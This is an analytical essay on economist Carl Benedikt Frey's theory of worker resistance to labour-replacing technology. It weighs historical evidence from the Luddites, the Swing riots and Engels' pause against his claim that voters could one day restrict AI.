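# Carl Benedikt Frey on the Luddites, worker resistance and the risk of a backlash against AI

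## Frey's argument about who resists new technology

Carl Benedikt Frey is an economist and economic historian who is associate professor of AI and work at the University of Oxford's Internet Institute. He drew wide attention in 2013 for a study with Michael Osborne in which they estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were exposed to automation. INET Oxford, the economics institute where Frey is a senior fellow, says the Bank of England and President Obama's economic advisers have used the study's method. He has since written two long histories of technology, *The Technology Trap* (2019) and *How Progress Ends* (2025).

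People have often fought machines that made later generations richer, and the earlier book is largely an attempt to explain when they fight and when they win. The best-known case is the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. Frey treats them as one group among many machine breakers, in Britain, France, Germany and China. His explanation has three premises:

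1. People judge a technology by what it does to their own incomes, and those who expect to lose by it resist.
2. Whether the losers can block it depends on who holds political power.
3. Workers today have more power than the Luddites had, above all because they can vote.

Frey concludes from these that the "technology trap" could return. This is his term for a state in which rulers regularly block labor-replacing technology for fear of unrest, so that growth stalls. In *Is There a Technology Trap?*, a review of Frey's book in Law & Liberty, Michael Munger retells an old story that illustrates the rulers' reasoning. An engineer offered the Roman emperor Vespasian a cheap way to haul heavy columns to the Capitol. Vespasian paid him well for the idea but refused to use it, saying, "You must let me feed my poor commons." Frey warns that modern governments could come to think the same way, but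 he gives no date or probability.

### Replacing and enabling technology

Frey divides new technologies into two kinds to explain which ones meet resistance. A replacing technology does tasks that workers were paid to do, as the power loom did with hand-loom weaving. An enabling technology makes workers more productive or gives them new tasks. The telescope, for example, let astronomers see the moons of Jupiter, and it put nobody out of work because nobody had been paid to do this another way. Frey also gives the example of New York's lamplighters, who lost their trade when electric lighting replaced gas lamps, although the city got better light. A technology can therefore benefit the public and still give a particular group good reason to oppose it.

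Several reviewers think the division fails when applied to real cases. Munger calls it "not as meaningful as Frey appears to believe" and offers the cash machine as a counterexample. It clearly replaced tellers in counting deposits and withdrawals, but it also made bank branches cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them. Tellers moved on to work that machines could not do, such as dealing with unhappy customers, and mass layoffs did not follow. Munger adds that the cash machine did not literally cause the extra teller jobs, which he attributes to wider adjustments in the economy, including its growing wealth.

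Richard Ngo's *Book review* (2019), posted on the forum LessWrong, explains further why the line between enabling and replacing technologies is blurry. According to Frey, an enabling technology becomes a replacing one once demand for the product is saturated. If a machine lets each teller serve twice as many customers, the bank keeps all its tellers only if it can find twice as many customers. That depends on the wider economy and hardly at all on the machine. Ngo asks whether anyone can tell in advance which kind a technology will be, or whether we have to wait a few decades and look at the job statistics.

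The reviewer for City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, also accuses Frey of classifying technology by its outcome, as replacing where wages fell and enabling where they rose. The review gives two examples from the book. In the Industrial Revolution, the gig mill, a machine for finishing cloth, let one man and two boys do the work of eighteen men and six boys, and Frey counts that era's machinery as replacing. The assembly line cut the time needed to assemble a Model T from about twelve hours to one and a half between 1913 and 1914, yet Frey counts that era's machinery as enabling.

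The charge of circularity seems right when Frey labels whole eras, but his distinction between replacing and enabling technologies holds up better when it describes what a machine does to a particular group of workers at a particular time. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work around 1700, and 300 hours on the newest machines by about 1795. The machines replaced hand spinners, but the abundance of cheap yarn increased the demand for weaving and gave hand-loom weavers a golden age from about 1780 to 1800. Then the power loom replaced the weavers. The spinning machine was therefore a replacing technology for spinners and an enabling one for weavers. That is enough for a theory of who resists, provided that we can observe the machine and the loss separately from the protest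 they are supposed to explain.

### Why Frey says the Luddites "were right"

In a 2019 CNN article, *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt*, Frey wrote that the Luddites "were right to fight back". He meant that resistance was in their own interests, because they were not going to share in the gains from industrialization and knew it. He did not mean that Britain would have been better off had they won. In the same article, he called the long-run benefits of industrialization indisputable and warned that blocking new technology deprives a society of growth.

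The weavers' wages support this. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, all the data suggest that hand-loom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. A weaver aged 25 in 1806 was 39 by 1820, and close to 60 when British wages in general began their long rise. Such a weaver got little benefit from their grandchildren being better off. But the power loom probably does not explain the whole fall in wages, which began before power looms had spread far. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to set up in, and thousands had crowded into it during the good years.

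### Engels' pause and the dispute over wages

Frey also argues more broadly that workers in general waited decades for a share of the gains. According to the CNN article, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1770 and 1840, while average real wages stagnated and the industrialists' rate of profit doubled. Economic historians call these decades "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845.

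The 46 percent figure comes from Allen (2009), *Engels' pause*, the paper that coined the phrase. It covers 1780 to 1840, so the article's starting date is ten years too early. Allen estimates that real wages rose by 12 percent over those sixty years, and he says it is only a slight exaggeration to call them constant. His figures also show that the pause was uneven. From 1760 to 1800, wages grew slightly faster than output per worker. Between 1800 and 1830, wages did not grow at all, while output per worker grew by 0.63 percent a year. Wages began to rise after 1830, and from 1860 to 1900 they grew faster than output.

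Other historians dispute almost every number here. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, responds to both Frey and Allen, and says that Allen's method, correctly applied, gives a 39 percent rise in output per worker. The wage figure depends on whose pay and which prices go into it. Of the four indexes below, Charles Feinstein's, the source of the 12 percent, shows the least wage growth and Gregory Clark's shows the most. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, point out that most estimates multiply a day's wage by a guess at the number of days worked. They avoid the guess by using the pay of workers on yearly contracts.

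| Estimate, Britain or England, 1780 to 1840 | Rise |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, same method corrected by Crafts | 39% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay with Allen's cost-of-living index | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

Clark's figures show no lag between wages and output over the period as a whole, and Humphries and Weisdorf's show hardly any. Allen replies that some parts of Clark's price index are better than Feinstein's and others worse, that an index combining the best parts of both is much closer to Feinstein's, and that even Clark's series shows wage growth pausing for a time. Crafts, who has no stake in Allen's argument, also sees no good reason to prefer the two optimistic series. On balance, these papers suggest that wages lagged behind output, but by less than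 Frey says.

Crafts's more damaging point is that labor's share of national income did not fall, as Frey says it did. Workers judge their wages against the price of bread and rent, but labor's share depends on wages relative to the price of what employers sell. Because British manufactures, especially cotton, were quickly getting cheaper, wages measured against the price of what the economy produced kept up with output over the first half of the nineteenth century. Crafts puts labor's share at about 56 percent in 1800 and 60 percent in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44 percent. The share going to profits also grew in Crafts's figures, but at the expense of landlords.

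The pause in wage growth may also have had causes other than machines taking workers' jobs. In Allen's model, better technology acts as if it added workers, because each worker can do more, and the economy then has too little capital to equip them all. Since capital is scarce and labor is a poor substitute for it, profits rise and wages stall. Capitalists save and invest part of their profits, and by the middle of the century the stock of capital has caught up and wages rise with output again. When Allen takes technical progress out of the simulation, there is no growth and no rise in inequality, but the pause also disappears if he takes out the population boom instead. Crafts and Mills, in *Considering the Counterfactual*, likewise attribute the very slow growth of wages largely to shocks that raised population growth.

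Frey's first premise can hold despite all of this, because it concerns the people a machine displaces, not the average worker. Acemoglu and Johnson, who know the wage debate well, call the collapse in weaving "incontrovertible". The evidence for Engels' pause matters more to Frey's separate claim that the grievance spread far beyond a few trades. In making that claim, he states as settled something that is still in dispute.

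### A test: threshing machines and the Swing riots

If people's attitudes to technology depend on how it affects their incomes, protest should be more common where machines that replace workers arrived. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth tested this using the Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, the largest wave of unrest in English history. The riots included more than 3,000 cases of arson, machine breaking and other attacks across 45 counties. They were named after Captain Swing, an imaginary figure whose signature appeared on threatening letters to farmers.

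The machine was the thresher, which separates grain from its husks. Farm laborers had done this by hand with a flail, and the work brought in up to half of their winter income. A horse-driven thresher made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one about ten times. The thresher created no new skilled trade, and horses, women and boys did the remaining work.

Nobody had records of where threshing machines were, so Caprettini and Voth (2020) compiled their own for *Rage against the Machines*. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, printed between January 1800 and July 1830, for the words "threshing machine" and found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes. Some offered a farm for sale or lease with a thresher on it, and others came from manufacturers who listed their customers. They added machines mentioned in official surveys of agriculture and matched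 the result to riot records for 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1 percent of the parishes where they found a thresher, compared with 13.6 percent of those where they found none.

That gap alone does not show that the machines caused the riots. Farmers who feared a riot may have put off buying a thresher, or some hidden trait of a parish may have encouraged both machines and unrest. Caprettini and Voth therefore used heavy clay soil, which affected where threshers were adopted but should not otherwise have affected riots. Early threshers were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay, so farmers there tended to grow other cereals and had less use for the machine. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many threshers as parishes with none, and about half as many riots. Soil type had no relation to poor relief, population density, the amount of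 land under cereals or unrest before 1830.

This is good evidence, with two weak points. The first is that soil could have affected riots in another way, since wheat and oat farming may have differed in their seasons of work or their dependence on one price. The check against earlier unrest helps less than it seems to, because the records show fewer than seven incidents per hundred parishes in the seventy years before Swing. The second is the size of the effect. The soil method implies that each additional thresher brought more than six extra riots, when the average parish had 0.3. This is largely because the newspapers missed most machines. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshers, only 36 had one advertised. If the advertisements covered about one machine in nine everywhere, the effect per actual machine would be nearer 0.7 of a riot, which is still large.

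In 1830 the harvest was also poor, the weather was bad, and news had come of revolutions in France and Belgium. Unrest was more common close to Elham, the Kent village where it began, which suggests that riots in one parish encouraged others nearby. Caprettini and Voth had too little data to control for Irish immigration or for anger at the Poor Laws, the early welfare system. Their fullest comparison of parishes accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the number of riots. Threshing machines made riots more likely, but whether a given parish rioted depended mostly on other factors.

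Two further results from Caprettini and Voth fit a narrower version of Frey's premise, in which people resist when a machine takes their income and they have nothing to fall back on. The two put it the same way in a summary for LSE Business Review. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, the link between threshing machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the remoter half, presumably because laborers could leave for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which laborers once kept a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these findings suggestive because the soil method is too weak to use on half the sample.

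Even that version doesn't fit the hand spinners well. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that hand spinning employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8 percent of the British population, nearly all of them women. Machines eliminated this work within a few decades. Rioters attacked spinning machines in the 1770s, but the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond found no further attempts to stop the machines after the riots of 1779. They attributed this to new jobs in weaving, but Schneider's evidence contradicts that explanation. When the Poor Law commissioners surveyed parishes for their 1834 report, 34 percent of the 1,563 that replied had little or only irregular work for women, and another 14 percent had none. The spinners were a larger group than the Luddites and lost their livelihoods for longer, yet they hardly fought back after the first few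 years. They may have found it hard to organize because they were scattered and fitted spinning around farm labor. Some of their households also included a weaver, and for a while those households may have gained more from cheap yarn than they lost.

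## How the British state defeated the machine breakers

Frey's second premise is that workers can stop a machine only if they have power of their own or an ally in government. Before about 1750 they often had such an ally. In Frey's account, rulers had little to gain from labor-saving machines and feared what craftsmen might do if they lost their living. Rulers therefore usually sided with the craft guilds, the associations that controlled who could practise a trade in a town and how.

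Frey and the Citigroup economist Rahbari write in their 2019 column *Automation and its enemies* that many European cities banned automatic looms in the seventeenth century for fear of unrest. The economic historian Joel Mokyr describes an earlier case from Nuremberg in his 1992 essay *Technological Inertia in Economic History*. A coppersmith there invented an improved lathe in 1561. The city council, influenced by the guild of red-metal turners, made him promise not to sell it to anyone outside his own craft, and then threatened to imprison anyone who sold one.

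Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, describes how guilds could also hold back new methods without banning any particular machine. Fixed prices stopped innovators from underselling other masters, rules on how to make each product prohibited any other method, and long apprenticeships kept out newcomers with fresh ideas. But many guilds had begun as bodies for training and mutual insurance, and rulers did not always back them. In the 1560s, King Charles IX overruled the armorers of Paris when they tried to stop three coppersmiths from making a better helmet.

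### Why Britain changed sides

Frey gives two reasons why British governments came to favor machine owners. Merchants and industrialists, who gained from machines, had acquired political influence. British trade had also come to depend on mechanized production, so a government that blocked machines risked losing business to foreign rivals. Frey and Rahbari say Britain's governments were the first to side with inventors against rioting workers, and that this "might explain why Britain was the first country to industrialise".

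The idea is older than Frey's book. In his 1992 essay Mokyr argued that British workers resisted machines as workers elsewhere did, and that Britain's edge lay in a government that consistently took the innovators' side. His later paper explains why the losers turn to government in the first place. People can vote for a new technique in the market by buying what it makes, but they have no way to vote against it, because refusing to buy does not stop anyone else. The losers therefore try to take the decision out of the market. In slightly simplified notation, Mokyr writes a society's rule for deciding as:

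G = aM + βD + (1 − a − β)V

M is 1 if the market adopts the technique and 0 if it rejects it. D is the decision of some smaller body, such as a parliament, a court, a dictator or a violent mob, and V is the result of a popular vote. The weights a and β are the shares of decisions that the society leaves to the market and to the smaller body. Much of the political struggle is over these weights.

In 1551, Parliament outlawed the gig mill, a cloth-finishing machine that Frey counts as a replacing technology. The authorities enforced the ban until the last decades of the eighteenth century. Parliament repealed the law in 1809, after hard lobbying on both sides, which left cloth manufacturers free to decide whether to use the machine.

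### Petitions, laws and troops

Through much of the eighteenth century, local officials often pressed employers to respect custom, and magistrates had the power to set wages. Parliament then dismantled this system, leaving fewer laws that workers could ask to have enforced. It banned unions in the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800, repealed the old rules of the woolen trade in 1809, and abolished compulsory apprenticeship in 1814. By then, magistrates had also lost their power over wages. Frey and Rahbari say that workers often petitioned Parliament to block machinery and that Parliament ignored them, which describes the years around 1800 better than the century before.

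The Luddite risings began early in 1811 among the stocking and lace makers around Nottingham, Leicester and Derby. The Luddites destroyed about 1,000 of the area's roughly 25,000 stocking frames (knitting machines) in at least 100 attacks over about a year. The movement reached the woolen workers of Yorkshire in January 1812 and the cotton weavers of Lancashire in April. Further waves of frame breaking followed in the winter of 1812 to 1813, in 1814 and in 1816.

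The framework knitters earned their living on the stocking frame, an old machine that they usually rented from the hosiers who employed them, so it was not a replacing technology. They objected to low pay and to "cut-ups", cheap stockings that employers had cut from wide pieces of knitted cloth. The media scholar Gavin Mueller, in National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally*, also stresses the Luddites' pride in their craft and their complaints about shoddy goods. Yorkshire fits Frey's theory much better. The croppers there, who trimmed the surface of woolen cloth by hand, attacked shearing frames that did the same job. According to The New World, a British newspaper, the Spen Valley had no croppers left twenty years after the Luddites attacked Rawfolds Mill.

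Frame breaking had been a serious crime since 1788. The Act of that year, in The Statutes Project's *Protection of Stocking Frames*, punished it with seven to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. In February 1812 the government asked Parliament to make it a capital crime. Opponents in the House of Commons complained that "our long list of capital offences was already sufficiently disgraceful", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The government's supporters argued that nobody would inform on the frame breakers under the old law. One member replied, in Hansard's report of the February 20 debate, that the new law might take men's lives without restraining their offences.

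The bill became law on March 20, 1812. The text in The Statutes Project's *The Frame Breaking Act* prescribes death for breaking a stocking or lace frame and sets the law to expire on March 1, 1814. To stop villagers from keeping quiet about attacks, the Act also required anyone who had a rented frame in the house when Luddites smashed it to tell the owner within 24 hours of finding out and go before a magistrate within 48, or face a fine and prison. On December 20, 1813, before the Act expired, Parliament replaced death with transportation for seven years to life, under a second *Frame Breaking Act*. After the raids of 1816, it restored the death penalty on July 11, 1817, to last until August 1820, according to The Statutes Project's *Punishment of Persons Destroying Stocking or Lace Frames*.

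The death penalty of 1812 probably mattered more as a threat than in court. Judges seem never to have based a death sentence on it and to have hanged Luddites under existing laws instead, according to Wikipedia's *Destruction of Stocking Frames, etc. Act 1812*. One reason may be that the Act covered only the machinery of the stocking and lace trades, not the shearing frames of Yorkshire or the power looms of Lancashire. At York more than 60 men stood trial. Juries acquitted 30, and the authorities hanged 14 on a single day, January 16, 1813. The historian George Rudé put the number of Luddites hanged in 1812 and 1813 at more than thirty, which is a safer figure than Wikipedia's 60 to 70.

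The government also sent 12,000 troops into the Luddite districts in 1812. Frey points out that this was a larger force than the army Wellington took into the Peninsular War against Napoleon in 1808. Wellington did begin the campaign with fewer than 10,000 men, but reinforcements joined him within weeks, so the comparison exaggerates the scale of the deployment at home relative to the war abroad. Other measures are better evidence of how far the state would go. Between 1792 and 1815 it built 155 barracks in industrial districts, and it filled the most restless areas with spies.

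None of this ended machine breaking. In 1826 crowds in Lancashire attacked 21 factories and smashed about 1,000 looms, more than the Luddites had destroyed there, and the Swing riots came four years later. The state did, however, assure manufacturers that it would defend them if they bought machines.

### Did this make Britain first?

The strongest version of Frey's claim fits the timing poorly. Machines had taken over most cotton spinning well before 1812, so the use of troops to put down the Luddites cannot explain why Britain industrialized first. If government support gave Britain its lead, it must have done so in the late eighteenth century, when the state was still enforcing some of the old laws and ignoring others.

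France offers the best comparison for those years. The historian Jeff Horn, whose work Frey and Rahbari cite, argues that French machine breakers held back industry more than English ones did because their attacks were part of a revolution. On July 14, 1789, as crowds in Paris stormed the Bastille, several hundred woolen workers marched into the Rouen suburb of Saint-Sever and burned or broke spinning machines. By the autumn, rioters in the area had destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies.

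The riot at Troyes, in Champagne, destroyed far fewer machines but probably had a greater effect for its size. On September 9 a hungry crowd killed the mayor, whom placards had accused of favoring machines. The next day the city's rulers banned mechanized spinning, even though this would put at least 800 people out of work. Leading textile firms quietly dropped their plans to buy English-style spinning machinery. Manufacturers told the National Assembly that they had stopped investing because crowds attacked the machines. Serious investment did not resume there until Napoleon took power a decade later.

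Horn contrasts this with the case of James Hargreaves, the inventor of the spinning jenny. After crowds in Lancashire wrecked his machines in the 1760s, Hargreaves moved to Nottinghamshire, an area already known for machine breaking, and started again. In Horn's view, he could do that because nobody in England expected a riot to turn into a revolution.

Horn's comparison supports Frey, but it suggests that which side a government favors matters less than whether it is secure enough to act on that preference. French policy did not favor the workers. The authorities hanged rioters at Rouen, and a 1791 decree provided compensation for owners whose machines had been destroyed. In Troyes, though, local officials were too frightened to defend the machines.

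The French case is also limited as evidence. Many of the machines that crowds burned at Rouen were English or copied from English models, so Britain was already ahead when the riots started. Fear of the crowd could help explain why the gap then widened, to about a generation by 1815, but there are other explanations. Even Horn says that war, poor transport, and shortages of raw materials and skilled workers helped hold French industry back under Napoleon. Charles Ballot, an earlier historian of French machinery, concluded that workers' hostility had not been a serious obstacle. Mokyr, who thinks resistance was more successful in France than in Britain, concedes that the size of the difference is hard to test, and in his later paper he calls the guilds only one of many factors in Britain's lead.

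The evidence on China is thinner. Frey and Rahbari say that resistance to labor-replacing technology lasted longer there, citing local workers who smashed imported sewing machines in the late nineteenth century. By then Britain had been industrial for generations, so the incident does little to explain why China did not industrialize first, though it is consistent with resistance having slowed China's efforts to catch up.

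### The rival account: competition

Frey and Rahbari take their sewing machine example from *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions* (Desmet, Greif and Parente, 2017), which explains the decline of resistance differently. Desmet, Greif and Parente agree that craftsmen fiercely resisted new machines, but argue that a guild could block one only while its town faced little competition from other towns. If weavers in one town keep out a better loom and weavers in the next town do not, the first town loses its customers, and its weavers gain nothing by resisting. English towns competed closely with one another much earlier than Chinese towns did, and the economists use this to explain why England industrialized so much sooner.

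Klaus Desmet and Stephen Parente had set out an earlier version, based on market size, in a VoxEU column. In a small market, a new machine does not pay for itself, so workers have no reason to organize against it. In a medium-sized market, the machine is profitable, but not enough to cover the cost of overcoming the workers, so guilds succeed in blocking it. In a large market with strong competition, the profits are big enough for firms to defeat the guild themselves or win the government over. In data on 55 Italian cities between the fourteenth and nineteenth centuries, guilds were less common in the smallest and largest cities than in those between, as the theory predicts. This is suggestive, but a city's population is a rough measure of its market, and the existence of a guild does not prove that it blocked anything.

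Desmet and Parente date the turning point about half a century before the Luddites, when governments in Britain and elsewhere began to rule against guilds that went to court to keep machines out. The soldiers of 1812 only completed the change. On this account, Frey is right that the British state sided with the manufacturers, but it did so mostly because of economic change already under way. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Frey also explains the state's choice partly by trade, though he claims the state could have chosen differently.

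Regional differences within England give the competition theory some support. Riots in the West Country between 1799 and 1802 kept the gig mill out of Wiltshire until after 1815. But the workers there could not stop manufacturers two hundred miles away in Yorkshire from mechanizing, and the woolen industry moved north while the West Country declined.

The threshing machine is harder for Frey to explain. The Swing rioters faced the same state as the Luddites, and the courts sent more than 200 of the machine breakers to Australia. Yet for at least a generation, most of southern England had far fewer threshing machines than before the riots. The hand-loom weavers, who had at least as much to lose, failed to stop the power loom. If the government's attitude decided these contests, both groups should have failed. Mokyr's theory can account for the difference because it also includes how much the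 losers stand to lose and how easily they can organize. Under Desmet and Parente's theory, the question would be how much money each machine made for its owner. Farmers with plenty of cheap labor may not have thought the thresher worth defending.

The Luddites might have succeeded if the state had not sent troops, even though they broke few machines. They destroyed about 4 percent of the local frames in the first year of attacks in the Midlands, and only a few hundred more in the later waves. If they could not have done more, the state overreacted, and Frey gives it too much credit for saving the Industrial Revolution. But thousands of people joined the attacks of 1812 in Yorkshire and Lancashire, including many whose own work was not at risk, and more might have joined if nobody had stopped them. A crowd also did not need to break most of the machines to get its way. The rioters at Troyes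 broke only a few, and manufacturers there stopped buying the machines for ten years.

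## Frey's case that voters could block AI

Frey's third premise is that workers who can vote have a better chance of blocking a technology than the Luddites had. The Luddites could petition Parliament or break machines, but they could not vote its members out. Britain tied the vote to property, and most citizens still lacked it after the reforms of 1832. In his 2019 CNN article, Frey wrote that people no longer have to "vote with sticks and stones". If enough people lose work to AI, they can elect a government that taxes, restricts or bans it, which soldiers could not put down like a riot. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) quotes a joke by the economist Wassily Leontief about tractors replacing horses: farms might have turned out differently if "horses could have joined the Democratic party and voted".

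Job losses can lead to a ban only if enough voters blame the technology for their troubles and want it limited, and a candidate offers to restrain it.

### The 2019 evidence: a poll and a candidate

Frey's main evidence that voters want limits was a poll. He wrote in the CNN article that 85 percent of Americans "support policies to restrict the rise of robots". *Automation in Everyday Life* (Smith and Anderson, 2017) reports the figure, which comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 4,135 American adults. Pew asked them to imagine a future in which robots and computers have moved beyond routine tasks and can do most of the jobs that humans do now. It then asked whether they would favor limiting machines mainly to jobs that are dangerous or unhealthy for humans. Frey's wording leaves out that the 85 percent were endorsing a rule for this hypothetical future.

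Another question in the survey is a better guide because its wording included what people might give up by limiting automation. Respondents chose whether there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines, or whether businesses are justified in automating if they get better work at lower cost. Respondents favored limits by 58 percent to 41, as did majorities of both Democrats and Republicans.

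Most of these people did not expect to lose out themselves. Only 30 percent of workers thought it at least somewhat likely that machines would do most of their own job within their lifetime, and 6 percent of adults had ever lost a job, pay or hours to automation. That fits poorly with Frey's first premise, that resistance comes from those who expect to lose. It supports his third premise, since a majority in favor of limits could be much larger than the group of displaced workers. But people with little at stake may not care enough to change their vote.

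Frey and Rahbari also noted that proposals to tax robots had entered debate in the United States, Europe and Korea, and that the entrepreneur Andrew Yang had made automation the key issue of his 2020 presidential campaign. These examples show that automation had become a political issue, but not that it won votes. The European Parliament had already rejected a robot tax in 2017. Yang's main proposal was to pay every adult $1,000 a month, which would have compensated people for automation without restricting it. He left the race in February 2020 after the first two contests.

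### Did robots elect Donald Trump?

*Political machinery* is Frey's most direct test of whether automation changes votes. Frey, Berger and Chen asked whether Donald Trump's 2016 gains over Mitt Romney's 2012 result were larger in places where industry was adopting robots faster.

Nobody had counted the robots in each county, so they estimated exposure from the local mix of jobs. They used industry figures from the International Federation of Robotics and divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas within which people live and work. The exposure of each zone is:

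exposure = Σ (industry's share of local jobs in 2011) × (national rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry, 2011 to 2015)

The sum covers 19 industries. A zone scores high if many of its people worked in industries that were installing robots quickly, whether or not its own factories bought any.

Trump gained more in counties with higher exposure. In the simplest comparison, a county at the 75th percentile of exposure swung to him by 1.33 percentage points more than one at the 25th. Much of that gap reflects other differences between the counties. When Frey and colleagues controlled for unemployment, education, age, race, manufacturing jobs, offshoring and Chinese imports, and compared counties only within the same state, the estimated effect of one unit of exposure fell from 2.015 points to 0.545. That reduces the gap between the two counties to about 0.36 points.

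Some local shock could still have affected both robot adoption and voting, so they recalculated exposure using each zone's mix of jobs in 1980, which recent events could not have altered. This raised the estimated effect to 1.309 points per unit, or about 0.86 points between the two counties. They also replaced American robot adoption with that of ten European countries, but with all the controls the result was too imprecise to be useful. The 1980 method is reasonable, but places that depended on heavy industry in 1980 may have turned toward Trump for reasons that had little to do with robots.

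Frey and colleagues then used the 1.309 figure to estimate how the election would have gone with fewer new robots. The table gives Trump's margin over Hillary Clinton in the three states that decided it.

| | Actual result | Exposure 10% lower | 75% lower | 95% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | +0.22 | −0.20 | −2.92 | −3.75 |
| Wisconsin | +0.76 | +0.66 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| Pennsylvania | +0.72 | +0.64 | +0.15 | −0.01 |
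| Trump's electoral votes (270 to win) | 306 | 290 | 280 | 260 |

Clinton wins only if the growth in robots almost stops, and even then she carries Pennsylvania by a hundredth of a percentage point, or a few hundred votes. The result also depends on which estimate is used. Frey and colleagues call 1.309 their most conservative estimate from the 1980 method, but it is more than twice the 0.545 they found without that method. With the smaller estimate, only Michigan switches to Clinton and Trump still wins.

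Trump's combined lead in the three states was under 78,000 votes, so almost anything that moved a small share of voters could have decided the election. The paper gives fairly good evidence that robots helped Trump, but weak evidence that he would have lost without them.

### Voters who blamed something else

The larger difficulty for Frey is that these voters chose Trump, who promised to limit trade and immigration, not robots. Frey and colleagues concede that he "barely mentioned technology at all". They argue that his pledge to bring back mining and factory jobs implicitly promised to restrict automation, since machines had taken many of those jobs, but add that few voters would have noticed.

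They also argue that the vote was a demand for change of any kind, and say exit polls showed that 82 percent of voters thought Trump the better candidate to bring it. The 82 percent was actually Trump's share among the roughly two in five voters who said that bringing change was the quality they cared about most.

In a 2014 poll that the paper cites, 35 percent of jobless Americans aged 25 to 54 said that technology replacing jobs was a reason they were not working, and 32 percent said the same of jobs going overseas. They blamed technology at least as often as trade, but only action on trade became a campaign promise. One likely reason is that a politician can blame foreigners for lost factory jobs without asking voters to give up cheaper or better products made by machines at home, though tariffs also raise prices.

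Frey and Rahbari also cite a Swedish study by Dal Bó and colleagues (2019), which found that the radical right did better where stable jobs were at higher risk of automation. This supports the link between automation and votes for political outsiders in a country with a much stronger welfare state. But the Swedish radical right campaigns mainly against immigration, so this too is not an example of voters opposing the technology itself.

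Frey thought the next wave would be different because most Americans now work in services that someone has to deliver locally. Foreign competition does not threaten those jobs, he wrote in 2019, but cashierless shops and self-driving cars do. Cashiers replaced by cameras and sensors have no foreign rival to blame. His more recent view of AI weakens this argument. In a January 2026 interview with the World Economic Forum at Davos, Frey predicted that AI would help accountants in Manila do work that accountants in New York do now, for a tenth of the pay or less. If that happens, New York's accountants could blame foreign competition, and politicians could again offer them protection from it instead of limits on AI.

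### From fast displacement to slow growth

In 2019 Frey feared that machines would improve quickly and that people would lose jobs faster than they could find other work. He pointed to nearly 3.5 million American cashiers and to the millions who drive trucks, buses and taxis. He has since come to worry more about technology that delivers too little.

In *How Progress Ends*, Frey (2025) argues that decentralized societies are good at exploring new technologies, that bureaucracies are good at scaling them up, and that growth stalls when institutions fail to adapt. In *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable*, an ECGI podcast episode about the book, the danger comes from corporate power and from politicians protecting their own positions, and workers are no longer the main obstacle. Established firms and officials can block a technology without any popular backlash, so this route to stagnation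 differs from the one in *The Technology Trap*.

Frey still writes about displacement. In *The 1970s Gave Us Industrial Decline. A.I. Could Bring Something Worse*, an August essay for the New York Times, Frey (2025) warned that AI could do to San Francisco, New York and Washington what deindustrialization did to Detroit. Unemployment among recent graduates had risen to levels normally seen in downturns, though he added that there was "little evidence" of AI taking jobs en masse so far. The decline of whole cities would matter politically because well-paid office workers support restaurants, shops and transit, and the people who depend on those would lose as well.

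At Davos, Frey described a second way AI could make politics more bitter. When an economy stops growing, he said, people can raise their living standards only at someone else's expense, and they come to assume that anyone who is better off has taken something from them. He added that heavy investment in AI was pushing up interest rates while governments were deep in debt, which could squeeze public services. If AI did not raise productivity "fairly soon", he concluded, "we are in a lot of trouble".

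Frey expects AI's effect on productivity to disappoint. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) notes that American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025, but by only 0.2 percent over the year on a measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder. These figures are weak evidence about models released since. His argument relies more on the need for someone to check what AI produces, a bottleneck he thinks better models will not remove. Frey (2026) wrote in the Taipei Times that AI's potential would remain limited until courts, insurers, regulators and professional standards caught up. His view had not changed by November 2026, when MoneyWeek published an interview with him (Partridge, 2026, *Carl Benedikt Frey*) under the headline "Don't expect AI to work miracles".

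Both fears can come true together. Frey said at Davos that if firms use AI only to automate existing work, jobs will lag behind productivity, which will itself grow only modestly. Workers would then lose their jobs while the economy gained little to compensate them with. But the two outcomes would lead to different politics. People who lose their jobs to AI have a reason to oppose it, while people in a stagnant economy are angry about housing, taxes or immigration and may want more of any technology that promises growth. Frey's account is also harder to test if both success and failure can produce bitter politics, unless he specifies in advance whom voters will turn against.

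### Loss of status

Frey also suggested that knowledge workers might object to AI. At Davos, he said many of them "are not prepared for the loss in status" it may bring, which he called a matter of meaning and purpose as well as economics. He said they could lose status if AI does their work or lets less skilled people do it more cheaply. Satellite navigation had the second effect on taxi drivers, because knowing every street in New York stopped being valuable and anyone with a license could compete.

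This complicates the distinction between replacing and enabling technologies. Navigation software enabled new drivers and took away existing drivers' advantage, even though it did none of the driving. A lawyer or accountant could likewise keep their job and most of their pay but still resent a technology that made their years of training look unnecessary. If people care about status as well as income, many more of them have a motive to resist.

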